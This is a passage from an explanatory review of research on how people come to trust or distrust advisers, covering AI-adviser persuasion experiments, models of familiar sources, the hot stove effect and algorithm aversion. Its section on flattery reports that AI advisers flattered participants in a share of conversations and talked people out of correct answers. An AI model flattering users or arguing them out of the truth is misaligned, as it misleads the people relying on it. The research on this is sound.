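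In the third experiment, researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against the correct answer that the student had been most confident about. Among students who received feedback, an adviser who had been right on every earlier question talked 67% out of a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. These students had good reason to trust the adviser, but that trust made them more vulnerable to the adviser's first mistake.

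Half of the students in that experiment got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed the hint if earlier hints had been right and 6% if earlier hints had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversation made the advice much more persuasive, but students seem to have learned from the adviser's record in much the same way whether they got hints or conversations.

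### Why people followed an adviser that was always wrong

In the first experiment, 61% of people still followed the adviser on the fifth question after seeing it make four mistakes in a row. Many had probably used AI assistants before, which could make this choice rational. If their experience was worth 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones, their trust under the Bayesian benchmark would still be 0.75 after the four mistakes. A user who started with a uniform belief would have trust of only 1/6, and on a question with two options she should choose the opposite of what the adviser recommends.

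That can't be the whole explanation, because these participants rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Many must have relied on an adviser they didn't trust. They had been unsure about the fifth question and may have had no better answer of their own. In the third experiment, where people were sure of their answers, only 21% followed the always-wrong adviser.

People relied on the AI advisers so heavily at first that a good record could add little to that reliance. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the AI advisers persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with them. After four correct answers, they persuaded 90%, but the increase was not significant. A good record may still have helped. The AI's claims were true more often in the first conversation than in the last, and one comparison that allowed for this found a rise from 74% to 90%.

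Across all five conversations in that experiment, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A perfect record also increased reliance on the AI much more than on the human. But the human advisers were other participants, and people might have relied much more on an expert such as a physicist. The human advisers also had to argue against their own first answer in about half of cases. Their messages were a quarter as long as the AI's, and they sometimes defended true claims with invented facts, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

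### Noticing errors but continuing to rely on the source

People had some ability to detect bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, which had no feedback, the always-right adviser persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while the always-wrong adviser persuaded 53%. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that arguing for the truth gave an AI adviser an advantage of about 17 percentage points when participants were 90% confident in their own answers, but only about one point when they were 50% confident.

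Yet people who had resisted the always-wrong adviser still followed it on the fifth question as often as others followed the always-right one. They did rate it as being wrong somewhat more often, at 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.0. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough of their answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Pescetelli and Yeung's hypothesis instead predicts that people's trust falls most when an adviser disagrees with them on a question they are confident about.

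Even when feedback revealed the errors, people couldn't tell why the adviser had made them. In the first experiment, they thought the always-wrong adviser was about as likely to be mistaken as to have been told to mislead them.

In earlier experiments, Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people could recognize good advisers without feedback when the advice was a number. A listener who doesn't know when the US Constitution was signed can still tell that someone who dates it to 1450 knows little about it. A question with two options gives no such clue, and a fluent assistant can explain away an answer that seems odd.

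Five conversations in one sitting, most lasting about a minute, can't show what people would learn from months of use. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants had 100 encounters with each adviser. But on questions like those Jones and colleagues chose, more conversations might not help people judge an adviser, because agreement was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy.

Participants may also have been easier to persuade because they earned nothing for correct answers and had little at stake in the questions, such as whether a shrunken Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball. All the evidence on how people judge AI advisers without feedback comes from students at one American university.

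### Flattery and agreeable advice

Sycophantic chatbots resemble the agreeable advisers in the dot experiments. Without feedback, Pescetelli and Yeung's participants rated agreeable advisers as more competent even when those advisers were less accurate, which suggests that sycophancy can earn trust. But Jaquiery and Yeung's participants showed no general preference for an agreeable adviser over an accurate one, which limits that conclusion.

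A chatbot can also flatter people while disagreeing with them. Jones and colleagues used another AI model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. An AI adviser had about 2.5 times the odds of persuading a participant if its opening message flattered her, after controlling for features of her first message such as its length and whether she disagreed. This is only a correlation because the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and friendly participants may have been easier both to flatter and to persuade. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%.

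People who reported enjoying effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. People who claimed expertise in the subject were not.

### Learning which sources lie

People can quickly learn which sources to distrust when they are shown the correct answers. In Schulz and colleagues' experiment, participants who got this feedback responded differently to the four news stations within the first seven rounds.

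A source can influence people even when they know it is unreliable. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* reports an experiment in which 204 people repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. One of three computer agents told them whether they had won, and they never saw the true results. They knew from the start that the agents told the truth 100%, 75% and 50% of the time.

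People learned most from the agent that never lied, as they should. But they were also more likely to repeat a choice after a favourable report from the agent that lied half the time. They had been told how often each agent lied, but not that a 50% rate made an agent's reports as useless as a coin toss. Relative to how much they learned overall, they also favoured good news over bad more strongly when it came from the less truthful agents.

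## Why familiar sources keep being consulted

In the cases described so far, people mostly misjudged how accurate a source was. *Communication with Unknown Perspectives* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2016) models people who know exactly how well informed every source is but may still pass over the best-informed one because they don't know how to interpret its answers. For example, a university administrator choosing a referee for a promotion case may prefer a generalist to a young specialist who knows the subject better, because she has read the generalist's letters for years and knows what "excellent" means in them.

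### What an opinion contains

People in the model face a new question each period, such as how fast the economy will grow next year. Each person combines private evidence with a perspective, which is a standing expectation she brings to every question. Her expertise, π, is the precision of her evidence (one divided by the variance of its error). It changes from question to question, and everyone can see it. In forming her opinion, she gives a weight of π/(1 + π) to the evidence and 1/(1 + π) to her perspective.

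Suppose an economist with an expertise of 2 forecasts growth of 2%. Her forecast puts two-thirds of the weight on her evidence and one-third on her perspective, which is the growth rate she expected before seeing that evidence. If she is a pessimist who started from 0%, her evidence must have pointed to 3%. If she is an optimist who started from 3%, it pointed to 1.5%. A listener needs to know her perspective to work out her evidence exactly.

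Let *v* be the precision of the listener's knowledge of a source's perspective. After she has corrected for the perspective as well as she can, the error in what she learns has a variance of

1/π + 1/(π²*v*)

Each period, the listener consults the one source with the lowest total of two terms. The first is the error in the source's evidence, and the second comes from the listener's uncertainty about the source's perspective. A source's expertise reduces both terms, because well-informed people rely less on their perspectives.

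A source with a predictable perspective is equally useful whether that perspective is close to a person's own or far from it, so consulting familiar sources is a different process from judging sources by agreement. In a related model, however, Williams (2023), in *Echo Chambers*, found that rational people who can't observe each other's preferences or starting beliefs give more weight to opinions close to their own.

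### How consulting a source leads to consulting it again

The listener also learns something about a source's perspective from each opinion it gives. Her *v* rises for the source she consulted, even if its answer was wrong, and stays the same for all the others. This gives the consulted source an advantage the next time she chooses.

In Sethi and Yildiz's main example, expertise varies between 1 and 2, and each consultation adds between 0.25 and 0.75 to *v*. A consultation adds most when the listener is well informed and the source is not, because she can then guess what evidence the source saw, and the source's opinion mostly reflects its perspective.

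Suppose the listener knows one source's perspective perfectly, but that source has the minimum expertise of 1 on today's question. The second term vanishes and the error is 1. A stranger has the maximum expertise of 2. If *v* is 0.5 for the stranger, the error is

1/2 + 1/(4 × 0.5) = 1

so the two are equally useful. If *v* starts above 0.5, a well-informed stranger can beat a poorly informed source however familiar that source is. The listener therefore keeps returning to everyone from time to time, learns all their perspectives, and eventually consults whoever is best informed on each question.

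If *v* starts at 0.3, the error from a stranger is at least 1.33. A familiar source with an expertise of 1 matches that minimum when its *v* reaches 3, since 1 + 1/3 = 1.33. Once its *v* passes 3, which takes at most 11 consultations, the listener never again consults a stranger, even when the stranger is the best informed.

If *v* starts below about 0.07, a single consultation is enough to make the choice of source permanent. At a starting *v* of 0.05, the error from a stranger is at least 5.5. After one consultation, a source has a *v* of at least 0.3, so its error is at most 4.33. The person who is best informed on the first question becomes the leader, whom everyone else consults from then on, and this leader always consults the runner-up. Sethi and Yildiz call this extreme opinion leadership. The leader need not be better informed than anyone else on later questions.

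| Starting value of *v* | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Everyone consults whoever is best informed |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | A single permanent leader can emerge |
| 0.07 to 0.25 | A single leader or separate groups can emerge |
| Below 0.07 | Everyone stays with their first choice |

Above the threshold, whom people consult in the long run is sure to be independent of history. Below it, early accidents can have a lasting effect, but people may still get to know everyone. In simulations with *v* starting at 0.3 and only three people, each person went on consulting both of the others 82% of the time.

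The low thresholds describe listeners who are very uncertain about a source's perspective. The standard deviation of that uncertainty is 1.4 at *v* = 0.5 and about 3.8 at *v* = 0.07, compared with 1 for the listener's initial uncertainty about the answer. Permanent attachment to a first choice is possible whenever *v* starts below 0.5, but it is certain only if the listener starts out at least about 3.8 times as uncertain about a source's perspective as about the answer.

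The main threshold also depends on how much expertise varies. If *a* is the lowest possible expertise and *b* the highest, the threshold equals *a*/(*b*(*b* − *a*)). When expertise ranges from 1 to 1.2, the threshold is about 4.2 instead of 0.5, so attachment is much more likely, although missing the best source also matters less. Familiarity gives a source more protection against slightly better rivals than against vastly better ones. If *v* is 0.3 for a stranger, the stranger needs an expertise of about 2.4 to beat a perfectly understood source with an expertise of 1.

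### Why people end up with a few experts

In the simulations, each person's expertise on a question was either 1 or 2. When the two levels are equally likely, a listener who knows one source has reason to try a stranger on half the questions, because her source is poorly informed on those. If she knows four sources, all of them are poorly informed on only one question in 16. Meanwhile, she keeps learning about the sources she already knows, and after about 22 questions on average, she no longer considers anyone she has never consulted.

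People in populations of 7, 10 or 15 ended up with three to five experts about 90% of the time. The chance of a person consulting everyone else fell from 82% in a population of 3 to 32% in a population of 5 and less than 2% in a population of 7. Sethi and Yildiz proved that when *v* starts below the threshold, any one person in a very large population will almost certainly consult only a tiny share of it.

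This narrowness does little harm in the simulations. Someone with four experts can find one with an expertise of 2 on 94% of questions. But this is because the computer redrew everyone's expertise each time, so no outsider stayed better for long.

### Separate groups and fields

People with the same history of consultations can still come to rely on different sources. Suppose *v* starts at 0.15 and everyone consults Ann, who has an expertise of 2 on the first question. Listeners who know a lot about that question raise their *v* for Ann to about 0.45, and those who know little raise it to 0.40. On the next question, Ann's expertise is 1.3 and Ben's is 2. The listeners who knew more about the first question do slightly better by staying with Ann, while the others do slightly better by switching to Ben. Each group then gets to know its own source better and eventually stops considering the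 other group's source.

In this way, a population can split into any set of separate groups, each with at least two people, even if their perspectives don't differ systematically. The proof shows only that each split has some chance of happening, and that chance may be very small.

The same difference in learning speed produces what Sethi and Yildiz call own field bias. Suppose a journal editor receives papers in physics and chemistry and can send each to a physicist or a chemist. Everyone has an expertise of 2 in their own field and 1 in the other. An editor trained in physics learns more about the physicist's perspective from a physics report than an editor trained in chemistry would. If *v* starts at 0.3 and the first ten papers are all in physics, the physics editor will send even chemistry papers to the physicist from then on. For the chemistry editor, it would take 11 physics papers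 in a row. If a chemistry paper arrives earlier, the editor learns about the chemist's perspective too, and matches papers to referees correctly from then on.

The bias is slight in this case, but the mix of papers matters a great deal. If nine in ten papers are in physics, there is a 35% chance that the first ten are all in physics and a 31% chance that the first 11 are. If half are in physics, the chance that the first ten all are is about 0.1%. Experts from a large field are therefore more likely to end up giving opinions on subjects outside it, which Sethi and Yildiz call large field dominance.

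*Culture and Communication* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2018) presents a later model in which members of the same group have similar perspectives, so listening to one member teaches a listener about the rest. Suppose *v* starts at 1/3 for outsiders, expertise again varies between 1 and 2, and perspectives within a group have a correlation of 2/3. Once a listener fully understands one member of a group, her *v* for the others rises to 0.6, above the threshold. In the long run, she therefore consults either all members of that group or none. In one simulated run with a group of three and a group of six, half of the larger group came to consult everyone in the smaller one, and the other half consulted nobody in it.

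Similarity can also close a group off to outsiders, because people start out understanding their own group better. With the same starting values, members never consult an outsider if the correlation is above about 0.96. Large groups are likely to close even at lower correlations, since they usually contain someone well informed.

### Good for the present chooser, poor for later ones

Suppose a listener has an expertise of 1 and relies on a source she understands perfectly, which also has an expertise of 1 on every question. A new source has an expertise of 2 on every question, but her *v* for it is only 0.3. After combining the chosen source's opinion with her own information, she can expect a squared error of 0.33 if she stays with the familiar source and 0.36 if she tries the new one, so she stays, which is the right choice for today's question.

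One consultation would have raised her *v* for the newcomer to 0.55, enough to make it the better choice from then on. As she got to know it, her error would have fallen towards 0.25, a quarter lower than with the old source. The old source is entrenched even though she knows the newcomer is better informed and she makes no mistake in any single choice.

In Sethi and Yildiz's main model, listeners care only about the present question, so the outcome is the best possible for the first chooser. Later choosers, including the same person on another day, may wish the earlier choice had been different. A planner who cared about later choosers would sometimes send people to an unfamiliar source, even if it was less useful for the present question.

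Even listeners who value future answers can settle on a small set of experts, as Sethi and Yildiz found in a simpler version of the model, where one consultation fully reveals a perspective. Another familiar source helps only when all the others are poorly informed, so the benefit of adding one shrinks quickly as the set grows. Listeners can reasonably stop adding sources if they expect every stranger to be, on average, as well informed as their current experts. But if they knew that a newcomer would always be better, as in the example above, listeners who are patient enough would accept one worse answer to get to know it.

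It is harder to get people to be patient when others will make the later choices. *Complementary Information and Learning Traps* (Liang and Mu, 2020) describes researchers who take turns measuring an unknown quantity and publish everything they find. One instrument is unbiased. A second is three times as sensitive but has an unknown bias, which a third instrument can measure. Each reading has a random error with a variance of 1. If the variance of the researchers' uncertainty about the bias is above 8, each of them chooses the unbiased instrument, because she would learn nothing about the quantity from measuring the bias alone. Yet one reading from each of the other two instruments would together give an estimate with an error variance of 2/9, compared with 1/2 for two readings from the unbiased instrument.

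Liang and Mu showed that this trap can't last if learning the quantity requires learning all the biases too. Otherwise, a funding agency may have to pay for research on the biases to end the trap.

### Learning the truth can strengthen attachment

In the *Supplement to "Communication with Unknown Perspectives"* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2016), people learn the correct answers after a delay. They can then look back at the opinions they heard and separate perspective from evidence more precisely. Consulting a source with an expertise of 2 eventually adds 0.5 to *v*, compared with 0.25 to 0.3 if the correct answers are never revealed. These listeners have not misjudged the source's accuracy, unlike other people whom verified feedback helps.

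When the answer comes out, the listener learns nothing more about sources she didn't consult, because she never heard their opinions. This feedback therefore increases the lead of the sources she did consult. If the answer comes out immediately, everyone is sure to stay with their first choice whenever *v* starts below about 0.12, compared with 0.07 otherwise. But separate groups become less likely, because people who consulted the same sources now learn the same amount about them.

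The result changes if people revise their perspectives over time. Everyone's perspective then moves towards the average of the observed answers, and in the long run they all consult whoever is best informed. This can take arbitrarily long if people hold their perspectives firmly. In the early periods, people favour a familiar source even more strongly for a given *v*, because people who are unsure of their own expectations respond less to evidence, and their opinions reveal less of it.

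All these listeners judge their own uncertainty correctly. *Learning Source Biases* (Hu, Kovach and Li, 2023) examines people who judge new sources by comparing them with familiar ones, but are certain of something false about the familiar sources' biases. Those errors distort what they learn about the new sources, so long experience with a source can mislead people about its rivals if they have misunderstood that source from the start.

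### Do people choose the most informative source?

The closest laboratory experiments tested how people choose between biased sources but did not vary how familiar the sources were. In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018), participants picked one of two sources with opposite biases to help them guess a hidden fact. They often chose the less useful one, most commonly because they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed.

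Montanari and Nunnari found that when two sources differed in reliability, people tended to pick the more reliable one even if the other would have been more informative given their prior beliefs. In Sethi and Yildiz's model, by contrast, listeners sometimes pass over a better-informed stranger for a source they can interpret. If people outside the laboratory also follow reliability, a newcomer known to be accurate should attract them more easily than the model predicts.

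## Why a better source can be dropped after early errors

Users usually have to try a new source to learn how accurate it is, and even an excellent source may get one of its first answers wrong. A user who gives up on it then never sees the later answers that would have changed her mind. If she overrates a poor source, however, she keeps consulting it and soon discovers her mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. They argued that the effect can make people and organisations seem averse to risk and novelty even if they have no such trait.

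The listeners in the previous section passed over strangers they knew to be well informed, because they couldn't interpret them. In this section, the user misjudges how accurate the newcomer is.

### A better rival that fails its trial

Suppose a user knows from long experience that her current source is right 70% of the time. A rival is right 90% of the time, but she doesn't know that. She gives what she has heard about it the same weight as seeing 3 right answers and 1 wrong one, so her trust in it starts at 0.75. She always consults the source she trusts more, so she tries the rival.

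If its first answer is wrong, her trust falls to 3/5, or 0.60, and she goes back to her old source. If the first answer is right and the second wrong, her trust is 4/6, or 0.67, and she also goes back. The chance that she abandons the better source within two consultations is therefore

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19

After two right answers, the rival is much less likely to be dropped, because a mistake on the third would leave her trust in it at 5/7, or 0.71. Overall, the chance that she ever drops it is about 23%, and more than four-fifths of that risk comes from the first two answers.

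Once she has gone back, her trust in the rival doesn't change, because she no longer asks it questions. If its first answer was wrong, two correct answers in a row would raise her trust from 0.60 to 0.71, enough for her to return to it.

Now suppose the rival is right only half the time, so her initial trust of 0.75 is far too high. She has a 0.75 probability of dropping the rival within two consultations. Given enough questions, she is certain to drop every rival this poor, but she also drops nearly a quarter of the good ones.

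She can drop the good rival this easily because she knows so little about it. If her initial trust of 0.75 had the weight of 30 right answers and 10 wrong ones, one error would lower it only to 0.73, and the chance of her ever dropping the rival would be well under 1%. But she would then need at least three answers to drop the source that is right half the time. Denrell and March found the same trade-off more generally. People who learn slowly, imprecisely or with poor recall are more willing to take up new and risky options, but also more likely to persist with bad ones.

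### When it is rational to give up

This user considers only her next answer, while a more patient user would also consider what she could learn from it. Mathematicians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts, and each pull gives both a payout and information about that machine.

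After the rival's first error, the user expects it to be right 60% of the time, so consulting it again would give her 0.1 fewer correct answers on average than using her old source. The rival would have to be right twice in a row to overtake the old source in her estimate, and she puts the probability of that at 3/5 × 4/6 = 0.4. Working backwards from her last question shows that she should give the rival another chance if she has at least ten questions left, and otherwise return to her old source at once.

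Someone buying her only house may therefore be right to drop a new adviser after one mistake, but an estate agent who will face similar questions for years would be wrong to do so.

Even a user with an endless supply of questions may stop consulting a better source too soon if she discounts the future, valuing later answers less than earlier ones. Suppose each answer is worth 5% less to her than the one before. Switching to even a perfect rival would then gain her at most the equivalent of about six correct answers over her whole future. After enough early errors by the rival, that gain becomes too unlikely to justify consulting it again. A source that is right 90% of the time will occasionally start with that many errors in a row, so even a user who decides optimally can drop it forever. Economists call this incomplete learning. It becomes rarer as she puts more weight on the future, but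 its probability stays above zero as long as she discounts.

These calculations assume that the user remembers everything about a source she has stopped using. In *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (2007), Meyer and Zwiebel studied decision-makers whose information becomes more precise each time they accept an opportunity but returns to a baseline level each time they reject one. If the user's trust in the rival drifted back to 0.75 after she stopped using it, she would eventually try it again. She would lose some useful knowledge by forgetting, but she would also lose an undeserved bad impression.

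### Consulting a source less often

A user disappointed by a source may still see its answers when a friend forwards one or when her usual source is unavailable. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even if a bad impression only makes people consult a source less often.

Suppose users each ask a new source two questions. If both answers are right, they ask ten more, but otherwise they ask only one more. The source is right 80% of the time, but the share of correct answers users see averages only 73.6%. This is because an early error makes up a third of a three-answer record, while early successes are diluted in a record of twelve. The bias reverses if users instead ask ten more questions after any early error and only one more after two right answers, in which case the average is 86.4%.

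In Denrell's own example, which uses the same sample sizes of two, ten and one, the true average payoff is zero, but about 59% of learners end up with a negative average. The bias shrinks as people gather more observations, but it can be large when they have few.

A Bayesian learner knows that three answers are weak evidence and adjusts her trust less. Denrell showed that this removes the bias on average, so the average belief across all learners and all the options they might meet equals the true average. But most learners still end up with beliefs below that average. In Denrell's simulations of Bayesian learners with the same sampling rule, 53% did when observations were fairly precise and 58% did when they were noisier. With a fixed number of observations, the figure would be 50%.

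The two results are compatible because disappointed learners stop early and are only mildly pessimistic. The others gather more evidence, and some become very enthusiastic, so a few strong favourable beliefs balance many weak unfavourable ones. But when people choose between sources, a weak unfavourable belief can be enough to make them switch.

### What people learn when they withhold trust

Denrell's earlier paper, *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), applied the same reasoning to impressions of other people. We see less of people we dislike, so bad first impressions last longer than good ones. A bad impression is more likely to change if we keep meeting the person. This could explain why people think better of those who live or work near them, though there are other possible reasons, such as shared interests.

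Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested the effect of one-sided feedback. According to Dean's summary, *The Trust Gap*, 120 participants watched 56 short videos of strangers and decided whether to entrust each with €7.50. The money could grow to €30, and the stranger then chose whether to return half of it. Participants estimated that 52% of the strangers would share, but 80% did.

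Participants who learned what every stranger had decided, including those they hadn't trusted, raised their estimate to 71%. Those who found out only about strangers they had trusted, as in ordinary life, remained more cynical. People underestimated the strangers from the start, so the experiment is better evidence that one-sided feedback preserves a bad impression than that it creates one. The experiment also concerns honesty, and an honest source can still be inaccurate.

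People sometimes trust strangers despite having low expectations of them. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, describe two earlier studies of a similar game in which 64% and 56% of participants handed over their money. Only about 30% should have done so, given how likely they thought they were to get it back and how much risk they would accept in a lottery. The researchers attribute this to people not wanting to insult a stranger by appearing to doubt his character. Trusting out of politeness gives people feedback they would otherwise miss. A reader who cancels a newspaper doesn't have to face anyone she might insult, so the hot stove effect may be stronger for sources than for people.

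### Learning traps

A user may also draw too broad a lesson from an error. Suppose a source is unreliable only on recent changes in tax law. A user who gets a wrong answer about a new tax rule may stop asking it about tax at all, and never discover that it is excellent on the older rules.

Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, tested this kind of mistake with 101 people playing beekeepers. Cartoon bees differed in four features, such as stripes and wings. A quarter of the varieties, those with a particular combination of two features, were dangerous. On each of 64 rounds, participants saw a bee and decided whether to harvest honey from its hive. Harvesting earned them 2 cents if the variety was friendly and lost them 10 cents if it was dangerous. Half of the conditions gave feedback only after a harvest, while the other half also showed participants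 what would have happened at hives they avoided.

In a final test without feedback, people who had received feedback on every hive chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for those who had received it only on the hives they harvested. The second group more often behaved as if a single feature marked a bee as dangerous, so they also avoided many friendly bees. On average, they estimated that 36% of hives were dangerous, compared with 28% in the full-feedback group, though that difference could be due to chance.

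The mistake comes from never getting feedback on the avoided cases, not just from getting less feedback overall. Rich and Gureckis simulated a learner that received the same amount of feedback as one that learned only from its own harvests, but on rounds picked at random. The learner with random feedback didn't develop the bias.

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that persists despite extensive experience. In further experiments, people kept falling into this trap even when researchers made several changes that should have helped. Children may be less prone to it. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap, and learned the task's true structure better.

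However, Rich and Gureckis note that the simplest form of the hot stove effect, in which people wrongly give up on a single uncertain option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. People often explore more than they do in the simplest models. In the bee experiment, participants who could learn only by harvesting did more of it at first, apparently to gain information.

There is little direct evidence on whether people drop a better adviser after early errors. In the experiments on AI assistants and other advisers described earlier, participants could choose between advisers only after a fixed number of answers, if at all, so nobody could drop an adviser after its first mistake.

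Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, let people decide how much advice to read. Participants guessed the calories in a dish, saw an estimate supposedly made by an earlier participant, and could then ask for as many more as they liked. In one experiment, they read an average of 8.8 estimates when the advice was far from their own guess and 7.3 when it was close. Surprising advice can therefore make people seek more advice instead of less. But these participants were consulting many advisers and didn't learn the right answers, so the experiment can't show how they would treat a single adviser after a proven error.

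### Why an established source is better protected

The hot stove effect does not in itself favour older sources. Someone using the dominant source for the first time may also encounter an early error and leave. In the worked case, about 77% of users who try the better rival stay with it, so it would still become dominant if everyone tried it and their early experiences were independent of one another.

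An established source has an advantage with its existing users, though. If the user's trust of 0.70 in her old source rests on 700 right answers in 1,000, 167 errors in a row would be needed to bring that trust below 0.60, the level it fell to for the rival after a single error.

Users who learn from each other's experience may also share bad luck. If 1,000 people each try the rival separately, about 190 leave within two answers. If they all rely on one published test of its first two answers, there is a 19% chance that all 1,000 leave. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a "Collective Hot Stove Effect", in which a group is more likely to correct an overestimate of an option than an underestimate. An underestimate of a popular source has more chances of being corrected, because a user who has left it keeps hearing about it from friends who haven't.

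The user may also be unable to avoid the dominant source, which may be the search engine preset on her phone or the database her employer pays for. If the 90% source in the worked case were such a default, she would see more of its answers after the first error, and two right ones would restore her trust. If it is a newcomer she has to seek out, she sees no more of its answers once she stops using it, so her trust can't recover this way.

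*Information sampling, judgment and the environment* (Le Mens, Denrell and colleagues, 2019) shows how strong this protection can be. In one example, an inferior option has a true quality of 2 and a better one has 2.5. Individual experiences vary widely, and people update their estimates after each one. If the options are equally popular, the average estimates settle at about 1.2 for the inferior option and 2.0 for the better one. Both are too low, but the better option is still ahead. If the inferior option is so popular that people who rate the two equally are about seven times as likely to choose it, the estimates become 1.8 for the inferior option and 1.4 for the better one. People now judge the inferior option fairly accurately because they keep trying it, but they seriously underrate the better one.

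This protection depends on popularity mainly bringing back people who dislike an option, because their low estimates can then rise. If it mainly brings back people who already like the option, their high estimates can fall, and popularity can lower the option's average rating. Le Mens and colleagues examined the first stays of 455,903 members of a hotel group's loyalty programme, using the number of recent TripAdvisor ratings to measure each hotel's popularity. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in popularity raised the odds of a return within 180 days by about 8% among guests who had rated their stay 1 out of 10, and lowered the odds by about 3% among those who had rated it 10. This is the pattern that protects popular options, but the effects are small, and the analysis doesn't show that guests' opinions improved after they returned.

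Social pressure can also keep people away from a source they have never tried. Le Mens and colleagues give the example of a teenager who has no strong opinion of his parents' music but avoids it for fear of looking uncool. In their model, when two groups each avoid what the other likes, each group rates its own favourite about right and underrates the other's, even if the two are equally good. This kind of avoidance splits the audience instead of giving everyone the same dominant source, as a shared default can.

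## How trust changes after human and algorithmic errors

The users in the previous section dropped good sources even though they gave each error its proper weight. Psychologists have long suspected that people also overreact to errors, and that they forgive a person more readily than a machine. If so, users could leave even an accurate source with a long record for a worse one.

### Why trust may fall faster than it rises

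In 1993, the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that people said bad news about nuclear power lowered their trust much more than good news raised it. He attributed this to an asymmetry principle, that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern among 396 people in Britain asked about genetically modified food. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice and how much they would pay for it. People formed opinions of advisers quickly, and a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain.

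Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), about nuclear power and the food supply, found that people's existing trust in the industry, as well as the type of news, influenced their response.

Trust can fall more after an error than it rises after a correct answer without any bias. Under the Bayesian benchmark, a user who has found 80 of a source's 100 answers correct has trust of 0.79. Another error would lower her trust by almost four times as much as another correct answer would raise it, because she expects correct answers and learns little from them. The question is whether people react to errors more strongly than this.

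A simple rule separates the two effects. Let *T* be a user's trust. After a correct answer, it rises by a fraction *u* of its distance from 1. After an error that she notices, it falls by a fraction *d* of its current level:

correct answer: *T* becomes *T* + *u*(1 − *T*)

visible error: *T* becomes *T* − *dT*

Suppose the source has accuracy *p* and she notices every error. Her average trust stops changing when the expected rise, *pu*(1 − *T*), equals the expected fall, (1 − *p*)*dT*. This happens at

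*T* = *up* / (*up* + *d*(1 − *p*))

If *u* and *d* are equal, her average trust settles at *p*, the true accuracy. If errors count three times as much, so that *d* = 3*u*, a source that is right 90% of the time ends up with average trust of only

0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75

Under the benchmark, each answer affects trust less as the record grows, but here *u* and *d* stay fixed. With *u* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.15, one error lowers trust from 0.75 to 0.64, and the source needs eight correct answers in a row to regain it. Even after a thousand correct answers, one error would lower trust from nearly 1 to 0.85.

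Now suppose she notices only one error in five and the others don't change her trust. Visible errors make up 2% of answers instead of 10%, and her trust settles at

0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.02) ≈ 0.94

The figure is about the same if she mistakes the hidden errors for correct answers. So the same overreaction to errors leads to too little trust in one case and too much in the other. At any level of accuracy, her trust is right on average only if she notices one error in three, because the extra weight she gives those errors then offsets the ones she misses.

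People can trust a less accurate source more if its errors are harder to notice. If a person notices only one in five errors from a source that is right 80% of the time, her trust in it settles at 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the more accurate source, whose errors she always notices.

The rule assumes a fixed ratio between *d* and *u*, but *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that the ratio depends on the source. The study's 200 participants saw an AI's answer to a dot-counting question and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and then found out. The dots gave no clue, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. Li and Steyvers fitted a learning rule like the one above, on a different scale, with separate rates for the AI's errors and its correct answers. When the AI was overconfident, participants' general trust in it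 changed faster after errors (a rate of 0.46) than after correct answers (0.29). When it was underconfident, their trust changed faster after correct answers (0.51) than after errors (0.14).

People seem to have learned most from outcomes that showed them how to correct the AI's stated confidence. Language models tend to be overconfident, so on this evidence their visible errors should strongly affect people's trust.

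### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their first study, 361 participants played business school admissions officers. They had to predict how well real students had done, as a percentile among their classmates, from information such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

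Some participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, some made 15 of their own and saw the results, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for the next ten students. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, shows a similar change:

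| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. Among people who saw both sets of results, the model missed by 23 percentile points on average and the participants by 27. Someone who answered "50" every time would have missed by about 25, so the model was barely useful. But betting on their own estimates instead was a mistake, because those were even less accurate.

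In two further studies, 410 and 1,036 participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. The model missed by about 4 places out of 50, compared with about 8 for the participants. People who had seen it perform were again less likely to choose it. The result was the same in a final study, in which 354 people chose between the model and another participant instead of themselves. In three of the four studies, even people who had seen the model beat the human were reliably less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen it perform.

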